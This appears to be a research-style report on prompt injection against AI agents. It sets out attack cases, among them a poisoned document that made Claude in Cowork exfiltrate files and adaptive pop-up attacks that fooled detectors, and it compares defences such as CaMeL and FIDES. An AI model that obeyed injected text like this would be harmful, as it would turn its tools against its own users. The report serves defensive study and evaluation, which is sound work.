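A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting can be a poor predictor of its resistance in another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Opus 5 in computer use but about eight times as vulnerable in the browser. The two tests used different attackers, which may explain part of the difference between settings. Mythos 5 was also more capable than Opus 5 in several areas, including cybersecurity, so greater ability doesn't reliably bring greater resistance.

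The probes may also work less well on screens than on text. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, they prevented 70% of otherwise successful attacks in coding but only 28% in computer use. The gap was similar for Sonnet 5 but reversed for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which allow some comparison between developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition against leading models. The organisers chose attacks that tended to work on several models. Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of failing within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios cover coding and other tools as well as computer use, so only some involve a screen, and none of the attacks were adapted to Opus 5.

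Newer models seem to continue the trend. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in October, reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and faster model.

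Outside attackers sometimes find routes that a developer's tests missed. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, its assistant for office work, the security company PromptArmor hid an injection in a document and got Claude to send out a user's confidential files, according to VentureBeat. Cowork ran in a sandbox with restricted connections, but the sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the attack used to send the files. The attack worked even with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

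### Attackers who know the defence

The main reason to doubt these defences is that they often fail once an attacker studies them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and others tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

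Those defences were for text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar test on agents that look at web pages. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, imitates ten real websites. The attacker controls a pop-up and the page its button leads to.

The pop-ups resemble ones that people click every day, such as requests to confirm that they are human, sign in, or accept notifications or a browser extension. Clicking the button starts a download or opens the attacker's sign-in form or permission page. The button's destination is visible in the page's code but not in a screenshot. The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes to make 180 pages. They made one set for browser agents and another for computer-use agents, 360 pages in total.

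They measured hijacking at three levels:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent interacts with that page, for example by clicking or typing.
- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but couldn't see its weights. A language model rewrote the pop-up and changed its appearance using feedback from the defended agent, with at most ten tries per page. The researchers then ran each chosen page three more times. The table shows the share of runs that ended in Compromise for some of the defences.

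| Defence | Browser agent: fixed | Browser agent: adaptive | Computer-use agent: fixed | Computer-use agent: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Warning from *VPI-Bench* | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |

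Across all 21 combinations of defence and agent, the adaptive attack's average success rate was about 92%. But most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so adapting the attack could add little. Several of the same defences cut the success rate to nearly zero on easier material, pop-ups from *VPI-Bench* that state the malicious task openly. They apparently recognised openly malicious text but missed an ordinary sign-in request.

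SnapGuard did best against the fixed pages, mostly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's complexity, and the plain borders of the test pages set off that check. In runs with the computer-use agent, it allowed Diversion 77% of the time but no Engagement, because the attacker's sparse page triggered the alarm on arrival. Every Compromise in that condition came from a download, which needs only one click. Most of this protection disappeared once the attacker could change how the pages looked.

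In-Context Defense gives the agent four examples of cautious reasoning, which show an agent refusing to enter a password. It protected best on sign-in pages, the situation those examples cover. With this defence, the computer-use agent's Compromise rate under adaptive attack was 47% on those pages, compared with 70% overall. DeAction blocked many permission requests, but it also raised false alarms on harmless pages, some of which had an ordinary cookie banner. This happened in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

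Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to zero for both agents. To test the effect on normal browsing, they replaced the pop-ups with harmless, legitimate notices. The retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of these for the computer-use agent and 77% for the browser agent, up from 1.1% for both. On harmless pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, the rates rose from zero to 46% and 42%. The detector had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would stop an agent from using many websites.

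Even the zero result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker adapted to the retrained detector, because the researchers compared that figure with the success rates of the fixed pages.

The 92% average is weak evidence about the strongest commercial models, because the main agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that fell for the fixed pages about 90% of the time with no defence. The successful pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. Opus 5 fell for only 3.7% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, but that test used different attacks. Testing Opus 5 on AdaptiveVPI's pages would show whether it has learned to be suspicious of strangers' requests or mainly to recognise ones that look like attacks.

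For now, AdaptiveVPI most clearly shows that adding a detector or a warning does little to protect an agent that is easy to fool. Its attacks also resemble phishing, in which a request looks normal and only the destination shows that it is malicious. No detector can find that destination in a screenshot, but ordinary software could check it before the agent clicks.

### Can the problem be fully solved?

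OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre took the same view that month. The Decoder's headline, published after Opus 5 was released, is more hopeful, but the article explains that the zero result in the browser test depended on auto mode.

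The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. Training and filters can't offer the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give a database. They lower the success rate of tested attacks, but a new kind of attack can succeed more often.

Anthropic still describes preventing prompt injection as one of its highest priorities, and points out that one injection on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an attack on a public page worked at that rate and 100,000 agents opened the page, about 200 of them would follow the attacker's instructions. The harm would depend on what those agents had permission to do.

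## What does it mean for a perception module to pass on only inert information?

A perception module passes on only inert information when other parts of the system can use its output as a value, but that output cannot add to or change their instructions. Parameterised queries treat a website visitor's text in this way. Training and filters are meant to keep an attacker from fooling a model. This design assumes that the attacker will sometimes fool the perception module, so it gives that module no way to issue orders.

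Suppose an agent can make payments and send email, and its user uploads a picture with the request "pay this photographed invoice if it is under 100 euros". Someone has added text to the invoice for the agent to read. In an ordinary agent, a single vision-language model reads both the request and the photograph and decides which tools to call. If the added text hijacks that model, the attacker can use every tool the agent has. The agent might pay an invoice for 8,400 euros, send money to the attacker's account or forward the user's email.

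A developer can prevent this by choosing a perception module that cannot follow instructions, limiting its answers to a fixed form, or storing its text where the planner (the part that decides which actions to take) never reads it. Many systems combine these methods.

### Perceivers that cannot follow instructions

An object detector returns labels from a fixed list and the positions of the objects it finds. Text in an image can mislead the detector, as the word "iPod" on an apple misled CLIP, but the detector can't follow written instructions. For the invoice, a developer could train a small network to find the total and read its digits. The added text might make the network return the wrong total, but it couldn't make the agent forward any email.

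A perception module that passes on only inert information must be unable to follow instructions itself, and its output must be something the planner can't take as an instruction. Optical character recognition meets only the first condition. It gives no protection, because a planner that reads the transcript may obey the attacker's sentences in it.

Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, tried to get the same inability from a language model. Developers first train a language model to continue text and later train it to follow instructions. Jatmo starts with a base model that has had only the first kind of training. An ordinary model, the teacher, performs one task on harmless inputs, and the researchers train the base model to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If M is an ordinary model, P the developer's instruction, D the data and F the specialised model, then:

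ordinary application: output = M(P + D)  
Jatmo: output = F(D)

F can do only one task, so it never receives an instruction in normal use. Across seven text tasks, the best attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 87% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each task needs its own model, so the method suits applications that always do the same job, such as summarizing product reviews, but not general assistants.

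Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, got less encouraging results with an automated tool that generates and refines attacks. They trained three small base models in the same way to summarize reviews. The attacks succeeded in 10%, 25% and 11% of attempts, against 100% for a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the same task. Their results may differ from Piet and colleagues' partly because they used different models and a low-cost form of training. They also suggest that base models learn to follow instructions to some extent from web pages in their training data, such as tutorials. Unlike an object detector, a base language model can follow instructions, though it is less likely to.

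### Answers from a fixed set

Typed output is limited to a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number, or one item from a list. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects everything else, so even a completely hijacked perception module can only choose among the permitted answers. If there are N possible answers, an attacker can convey up to log₂ N bits with each one.

| Output | Possible values | Bits |
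|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| A point on a 1000 by 1000 grid | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 |

The last row assumes 95 possible characters, roughly what an English keyboard can produce.

The perception module has to report two things about the invoice, the supplier and the total. Suppose the user has three suppliers on file, with their account numbers. The module names one of the three, which takes 1.58 bits, and gives the total as either an amount from 0.01 to 99.99 euros or "100 or more", which takes 13.3 bits. Software then looks up the account number in the file. Text in the photograph can still cause a payment of the wrong amount, a payment to the wrong supplier, or no payment. But the user can lose at most 99.99 euros, and the money goes to a company they already deal with.

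*Trident* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in a design for agents that process messages. It separates control fields, which have a finite set of values, from payload fields such as free text, which stay sealed. Its software rejects any attempt to define an account number as a control field. The design also counts the information carried by the length of a list, the order of its items and the presence of optional fields, since an attacker who controls the answers can exploit these too.

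A plan usually needs several answers. If it asks k yes-or-no questions, there are 2 to the power k possible sequences of answers, so an attacker who controls every answer can choose among at most that many paths:

number of paths ≤ 2ᵏ

Three questions allow up to eight paths, and ten allow up to 1,024. The limit still holds if later questions depend on earlier answers, because each question at most doubles the number of paths. If the plan is complete before the perception module receives the photograph, it already contains all of these paths, so an attacker can select one of them but can't add another.

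The possible damage depends on which actions the module's output can select, not on how many bits it contains. If a plan has two paths and one deletes the user's files, a single bit is enough to choose that path. Willison describes a design in which an agent collects this month's invoices from a set of files and sends them to the accounting department. A separate model examines each file and answers only whether it is relevant. With 30 files, an attacker who controlled every answer could choose among about a billion combinations, but each one would only send some of those files to accounting. Typed output limits the attacker to what the plan allows, so every path in the plan has to be acceptable.

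### Text that the planner never reads

Some information doesn't fit a list. The payment may need a reference copied from the invoice, and a summary of an email has to be free text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed handling such text with two language models. The privileged model, which is the planner, has the tools and reads only trusted material, mainly the user's requests. The quarantined model handles untrusted material and cannot act. Between them is a controller, ordinary software that stores text in variables and carries out the planner's tool calls.

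For the invoice, the pattern could work like this:

1. The controller stores the photograph as $VAR1 and gives the planner only the user's request and the name of the variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model check whether the total in $VAR1 is under 100 euros. The controller makes sure that the answer is a plain yes or no before passing it on.
3. If the answer is yes, the planner requests the total, the account number and the reference. The controller stores them as $VAR2, $VAR3 and $VAR4.
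4. The planner orders a payment of $VAR2 to $VAR3 with the reference $VAR4. The controller fills in the values and makes the payment.

The planner reads only the yes or no and the names of variables. The text in the photograph never reaches the planner, so it can't make the planner forward email. Willison allows answers like the one in step 2 as long as software can check them against a fixed set.

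Sealed text is inert only for the parts of the system that don't read it. If the user later asks another assistant to review their bank statement, that assistant will read the reference and could follow any instruction in it. Willison therefore warns developers to treat everything the quarantined model produces as "potentially radioactive", even after another model has processed it. The text can also manipulate people. For example, a summary displayed to the user could persuade them to paste private data into the attacker's website.

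Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner can undo all the protection.

### The plan and the values it uses

The pattern also leaves a gap in step 3. The account number comes from the photograph, so the added text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account instead of the supplier's. The planner never reads the number, and the controller sends the money to the attacker.

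Programmers distinguish between control flow, the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them, and data flow, the movement of values between steps. The Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow. Replacing the account number is a data-flow attack, which corrupts a value the plan uses but leaves the plan itself intact.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in March 2025 and introduced a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with the researchers' example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can put an instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and a legitimate plan then sends the document there.

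In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan as a program before any part of the system reads untrusted data. The program is in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. For the invoice, it might look like this in simplified form:

```
photo = get_uploaded_photo()
amount = ask_quarantined_model("total in euros", photo, Number)
account = ask_quarantined_model("account number", photo, Text)
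if amount < 100:
    pay(account, amount)
```

Another piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. This provides control-flow integrity, the guarantee that only actions written in the trusted plan can run, in the order and under the conditions it sets. The program contains no line that forwards email, so no text in the photograph can make it do so.

To protect the data flow, the interpreter labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the label as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their origins, so `account` carries the label of the photograph. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for `pay` could accept an account number from the user's own list of suppliers and otherwise require the user's approval.

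The text can still change the amount. If it makes the perception module read an invoice for 840 euros as 84, the condition holds and the program pays 84 euros that the user never meant to pay. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that work from screenshots, calls this kind of attack branch steering.

Other software can inspect the program before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a model of all its possible runs and checks each branch against rules, such as one that money never goes to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. If a branch breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the problem and can try to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

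### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It pairs the tasks with attacks hidden in emails, files and other text. Neither AgentDojo nor the other tests in this section used images or sound. The guarantee about control flow should still hold for images and sound, because it doesn't depend on what the quarantined model reads. Success rates on ordinary tasks may be lower, though, since a model might extract information from a photograph less reliably than from an email.

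Three groups reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded in any of their tests, but all three found that CaMeL greatly reduced task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that CaMeL completed 31% of tasks, compared with 62% for an agent with no defence. They gave the planner fewer chances to correct its program than the original system allows, but put the original result at only about 35%. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

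These results conflict with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. The choice of model may explain some of the difference. A planner that writes the whole program without reading any of the data has to anticipate what the data will contain, and small models are probably worse at this. Stronger planners might therefore reduce the loss in task performance.

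Some tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying an account number found in a file. On banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that the CaMeL design completed 37.5% with its policy checks on, about half as many as a related design that allows controlled exceptions. The system can ask the user to approve a forbidden action, but people who get too many such requests start approving them without reading. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

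### Letting the planner read some answers

A planner that commits to a complete program can't revise its plan when it finds something unexpected. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner work step by step and controls what it may read. FIDES gives every piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. The planner reads a result directly unless doing so would make its context less trusted or more confidential, in which case FIDES hides the result in a variable.

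When the planner needs information about a hidden value, it can send a query to a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer. FIDES ranks these forms by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, through a choice from a list, to free text. For the invoice, the planner could check whether the total is under 100 euros, then order the payment with the other values still hidden. A policy could forbid payments after the planner has read free text from an untrusted source but permit them after a yes or no, which gives the attacker only one bit of influence over the decision. A stricter policy could also require a trusted account number.

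In this design, the planner decides on each step after reading the previous answer, so nobody writes the paths in advance. An attacker can still only choose among the planner's possible responses to the permitted answers, but a developer can't inspect all those responses beforehand, as they could with a CaMeL program.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner and 21 times against FIDES with its policies turned off. With policies on, no genuine attack succeeded against either planner. So the policies alone were enough to stop these attacks, and the hidden variables mainly helped the agent remain useful. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column covers tasks in which the right actions depend on what the data contains, as in the invoice example.

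| Setting | Ordinary planner | Ordinary planner with policies | FIDES with policies | Actions depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Policies cut the ordinary planner's average score across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of that loss. Some of the remaining failures came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy prevents.

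The version that Costa and colleagues tested didn't enforce the form of the quarantined model's answers, a step they considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about typed output.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested typed output directly. In this design, which they first presented in September 2025, the planner may read whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has approved. Free text has to stay in a sealed variable. The researchers built three agents:

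- A shopping agent needed to take account of product reviews. A quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was, and the planner received the median scores.
- A calendar agent arranged meetings by email. The quarantined model turned the other person's messages into a list of times chosen from fixed slots.
- A programming agent repaired faults in software. The quarantined model converted each bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers, and the agent had to work out the repair from these.

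| Agent | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Programming | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The defence didn't measurably reduce performance when a few numbers or times contained what the planner needed. It reduced performance a lot for bug reports, where much of the useful information is in the explanation. The invoice is closer to the first two cases, because an amount and a supplier are enough to make the payment. Finding a suitable form can take work, though, and the researchers needed considerable testing to choose the one for bug reports.

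Restricting output to a particular type doesn't always limit how much information it can carry. An integer with no upper limit can encode a text of any length, and so can a long list of small numbers. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't be a command, but they also limit the length of lists in case a model decodes one into text. A maximum value for each number would reduce the same risk from large integers. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation can still get through, for example when a bug report leads the quarantined model to point the planner to irrelevant code.

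### Why a fixed format can still carry a command

Developers often have one model send another a structured message in JSON, a standard format with named fields. This looks like typed output but gives much less protection if a field can contain free text. A form for the invoice might have fields for the supplier, the amount and notes. Software can check that all three are present, but the attacker's instruction would be valid text for the notes field. If the planner reads that field, it receives the instruction just as it would in plain text.

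In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026), Cheng and Tsao measured the difference. They built an email agent in OpenClaw and attacked it with messages meant to make it send unauthorised email. Of 22,899 different attacks from an earlier competition, 649 succeeded against a single agent running on GPT-5 mini. They then tried these 649 attacks on three other arrangements. In two of them, one agent read the email but couldn't send any, and a second could send email but received only the first agent's summary.

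| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, unstructured summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

The first row is 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked. Some of those might have failed on a second try against the same agent, so the table probably overstates the improvement in the other rows. The gap between 92% and 2% is more informative because both arrangements faced the same attacks. Separating the agents helped far more than structuring the message. The difference between 2% and 0% is too small to show that structure adds anything once the agents are separate.

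Even the last arrangement passes on more than inert information. The structured message included a free-text summary of the email, and some of the injected content got into it in 63.7% of cases. The second agent didn't act on that content, apparently because rewriting had made it less persuasive. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to survive the rewriting. In Willison's pattern, the second agent would never have read the summary.

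Twin Agent, a system by Hu and colleagues, allows free text but keeps it very short. One agent reads untrusted material and sends hints to another, which has the tools. On programming tasks, each hint was limited to 100 characters, or roughly 660 bits by the method used for the 200 characters above, and a detector inspected it. Twin Agent completed 62.5% of the tasks, about as many as an undefended agent, and none of the fixed attacks succeeded.

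A more successful adaptive attack took over the first agent completely and made it forward the attacker's text. The second agent then carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). When the researchers repeated each of the 11 attacks five times, none succeeded again, so chance played a large part. In a further test, longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. Hu and colleagues say the design offers no formal guarantee. It may be a reasonable compromise for bug reports, whose useful content is hard to put into a list. A payment agent needs it less because the amount and supplier fit into typed answers.

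### A component that judges actions without reading the page

Google has put part of this idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered content from the web page. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it, and the planner can then try something else. Parker says that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

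Chrome's arrangement differs from both because its planner still reads the page. An injection can therefore take over the planner, and the critic has to catch the resulting action. With the photographed invoice, the critic could veto an attempt to forward email, since nothing in the user's request calls for it. A payment to the wrong account would be harder to catch, because the user asked for a payment and the critic can't compare the account number with the photograph.

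Chrome has other protections for such cases. The agent is supposed to get the user's permission before completing a payment or sending a message, and Google has begun to restrict which websites the agent can use during a task. Parker gives no attack success rates for the critic, either alone or with these other protections, so it's unclear how much the critic adds.

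## Can an agent operate a computer if its planner never sees the screen?

A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before every step. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model receives the user's goal and the latest observation, chooses one action, and then observes the result. CaMeL's planner can't work this way because it isn't allowed to read untrusted data, and a screenshot can contain text from anyone.

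Mouse clicks make the conflict worse. A command to send an email has a fixed meaning, with separate fields for the recipient, subject and text, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor. It could log the user in, delete a file or open an attacker's website. A planner that can't see the screen doesn't know where to click, or even which program is open when the task begins.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner can operate a computer without seeing the screen. Only a few differences between screens matter at any given step, even though the number of possible screens is practically unlimited. For example, it may matter whether the browser is open or whether a website shows a cookie notice. The planner can write a branch for each case in advance. The researchers built a system called CaMeL-NOVA on this idea and tested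 it on ordinary desktop tasks.

### How the planner works without looking

The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and long general advice about using computers. It then writes one program, which an interpreter runs. To get information about the screen, the program calls a quarantined vision-language model, which can describe the screen in a short text, return the coordinates of a button or field, or report whether the task is finished. Other functions read the accessibility tree, a structured description of windows, buttons and text that computers provide for screen readers.

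A description is free text, which a program can't easily use to choose a branch. In a separate check, a language model therefore compares the description with a hypothesis that the planner wrote in advance, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The program usually tests only whether the answer was OK, which reduces each description to true or false. An attacker's text could cause a wrong answer, but neither the description nor the answer goes back to the planner.

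The planning method, NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"), has the program gather information, check a hypothesis about it, and only then click or type. Foerster and colleagues arrived at this order by studying which plans succeeded. They also added routines that most tasks need, such as closing cookie notices and recovering from a failed click, to the planner's general advice so that the planner doesn't have to invent them each time.

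### One task from start to finish

One of the test tasks was to browse a natural products database. When it began, the browser was already showing the website drugs.com, but the request didn't mention this. GPT-5, the planner in the main tests, wrote a program that did roughly the following:

1. Get a description of the screen and check whether it shows a website, an empty browser page or the desktop.
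2. Check for a cookie notice and, if there is one, accept it.
3. Search the open website, start a web search or open a browser, depending on the result of step 1.
4. Find a link to a suitable database, open it and look for a way to browse its entries, checking for cookie notices along the way.
5. Check whether the goal has been reached, and mark the task as done or failed.

In simplified form, the cookie routine looks like this:

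```
elements = list_page_elements()
notice = check(elements, "a cookie notice is visible")
if notice == OK:
    for wording in accept_button_descriptions:
        place = find_in_screenshot(wording)
        if place is None:
            place = find_in_accessibility_tree(wording)
        if place is not None:
            click(place)
            break
```

If there is no notice, the check returns FAIL and the interpreter skips the routine. If there is one, the program tries several descriptions of the button, because websites word it differently. Software compares the screen before and after each click, so the program can try something else if nothing has changed. Text in an advertisement might still mislead the vision model about where the button is.

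The example also shows what the planner misses because it can't see the screen. The right page was on drugs.com itself, and a person would reach it through the site's list of drug categories. GPT-5 couldn't see that drugs.com was open. Its program searches whatever site it finds, but then looks first for links to well-known outside databases such as COCONUT. Foerster and colleagues present this as a good plan, next to a worse one by Gemini 3 Pro with fewer branches. They also complain that the planner suggests leaving a website "way too often".

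### How much the plans have to anticipate

The researchers compared these programs with the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, the text benchmark. They also tested a version of the computer-use system that had a generic prompt and lacked NOVA and the separate check. The table shows averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use without NOVA | Computer use with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
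| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the plan. About 91% of NOVA's branches depend on a model's reading of the screen or on whether an earlier action worked, whereas 79% of branches on AgentDojo depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter.

Few users would read 213 lines of code to change a setting, so other software would probably have to inspect the plan before it runs. Keeping the planner away from the screen also helps privacy, because a company can host the planner without receiving the user's screen contents while a smaller open model handles perception on the user's machine.

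NOVA greatly improved results on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. One measure of success is pass@3, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in three independent attempts. On a set of 60 tasks, with the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the perception module, pass@3 was 18.3% without NOVA and 58.3% with it. Without NOVA, the program managed short jobs such as changing a font size but failed when a task had several parts.

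The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from checking hypotheses and how much from the general advice, because the version without NOVA lacked both. The researchers also developed the method by studying plans on OSWorld, the benchmark they tested it on, so some of the advice may work better there than on other tasks.

### What the headline figures compare

According to the paper's abstract, the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures are correct, but they compare several attempts by the defended system with one attempt by the undefended agent. The paper gives the number of attempts in its conclusion but not in the abstract.

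The 57% figure covers only tasks that the undefended agent had already solved. Foerster and colleagues first ran three undefended agents on OSWorld, allowing at most 15 steps per task. UI-TARS solved 60 tasks, the open model OpenCUA-32B solved 76, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109. These numbers exclude 30 tasks that the benchmark can't check automatically and counts as solved by default. The researchers then tested CaMeL-NOVA on the solved tasks, with the same models limited to perception.

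| Tasks | Perception module | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that UI-TARS had solved | UI-TARS | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| 76 that OpenCUA had solved | OpenCUA | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| 109 that Claude had solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| All 339 with an automatic check | UI-TARS | 15.0% | 22.7% | – |

With one attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 (28.4%) of the 109 tasks that Claude had solved in one attempt. With five attempts, it solved 62 (57%).

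The lower figure isn't perfectly fair either. Some of Claude's 109 successes were probably lucky, so a second undefended run would miss a few of them. The test set also leaves out tasks that Claude failed but the defended system might have solved. On the other hand, the 15-step limit lowered Claude's score. Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark with 15 steps, and its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. A stronger baseline would probably add longer tasks to the test set, and those are harder to plan in advance.

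The 19% gain comes from running UI-TARS on the whole benchmark. The defended system scored 29.0% in three attempts and the undefended agent scored 24.4% in one, a difference of 4.6 percentage points, or 19% of 24.4. Both scores include the 30 default successes. With only one attempt and the same 30 tasks included, the defended system would score 22.0%, which is 2.4 points below the undefended agent.

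Such a small loss is still surprising for a planner that never sees the screen. In three attempts, the defended system solved 77 of the automatically checked tasks. Undefended UI-TARS had solved only 60, so at least 17 of the 77 were tasks it had failed. This is probably because GPT-5 had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model as the planner. The results therefore combine the harm from isolation with the benefit of a much better planner. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare GPT-5's planning with and without screenshots.

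### Would better planners and more attempts help?

Foerster and colleagues expect success rates to rise as planners improve. In their tests, the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of perception model. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts, Grok-4 solved 10, and the others solved between four and six. Changing the perception model made little difference on the 60 tasks. The system solved 65.0% of them within five attempts with UI-TARS, 66.7% with OpenCUA and 68.3% with Claude, although Claude was by far the strongest of the three when it worked alone.

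This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In a single attempt, GPT-5 solved only three of the 17 tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. GPT-5 led over repeated attempts because it wrote a different plan each time, whereas some of the other models kept producing nearly the same one. The newer GPT-5.1 solved only six tasks in five attempts. With 17 tasks the ranking is noisy, and a model's general ability doesn't seem to reliably predict how well it plans without seeing the screen.

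The researchers also note that the system can write many plans at once, because no plan depends on how an earlier one failed. With Claude handling perception, the score rose to about 73% after 20 attempts, but each extra attempt adds less than the last. If every attempt had an independent 28.4% chance on every task, five attempts would solve 1 − 0.716⁵, or about 81%. The actual figure was 56.9%, so the system must solve some tasks easily and others hardly ever.

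Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k is an upper bound, since it assumes somebody can pick out the successful attempt. A benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but a user can't take back an email that a failed plan has sent. To benefit from five plans, the system would need to choose the right one before running it, or combine them into one larger program. The researchers suggest both approaches but haven't tested them.

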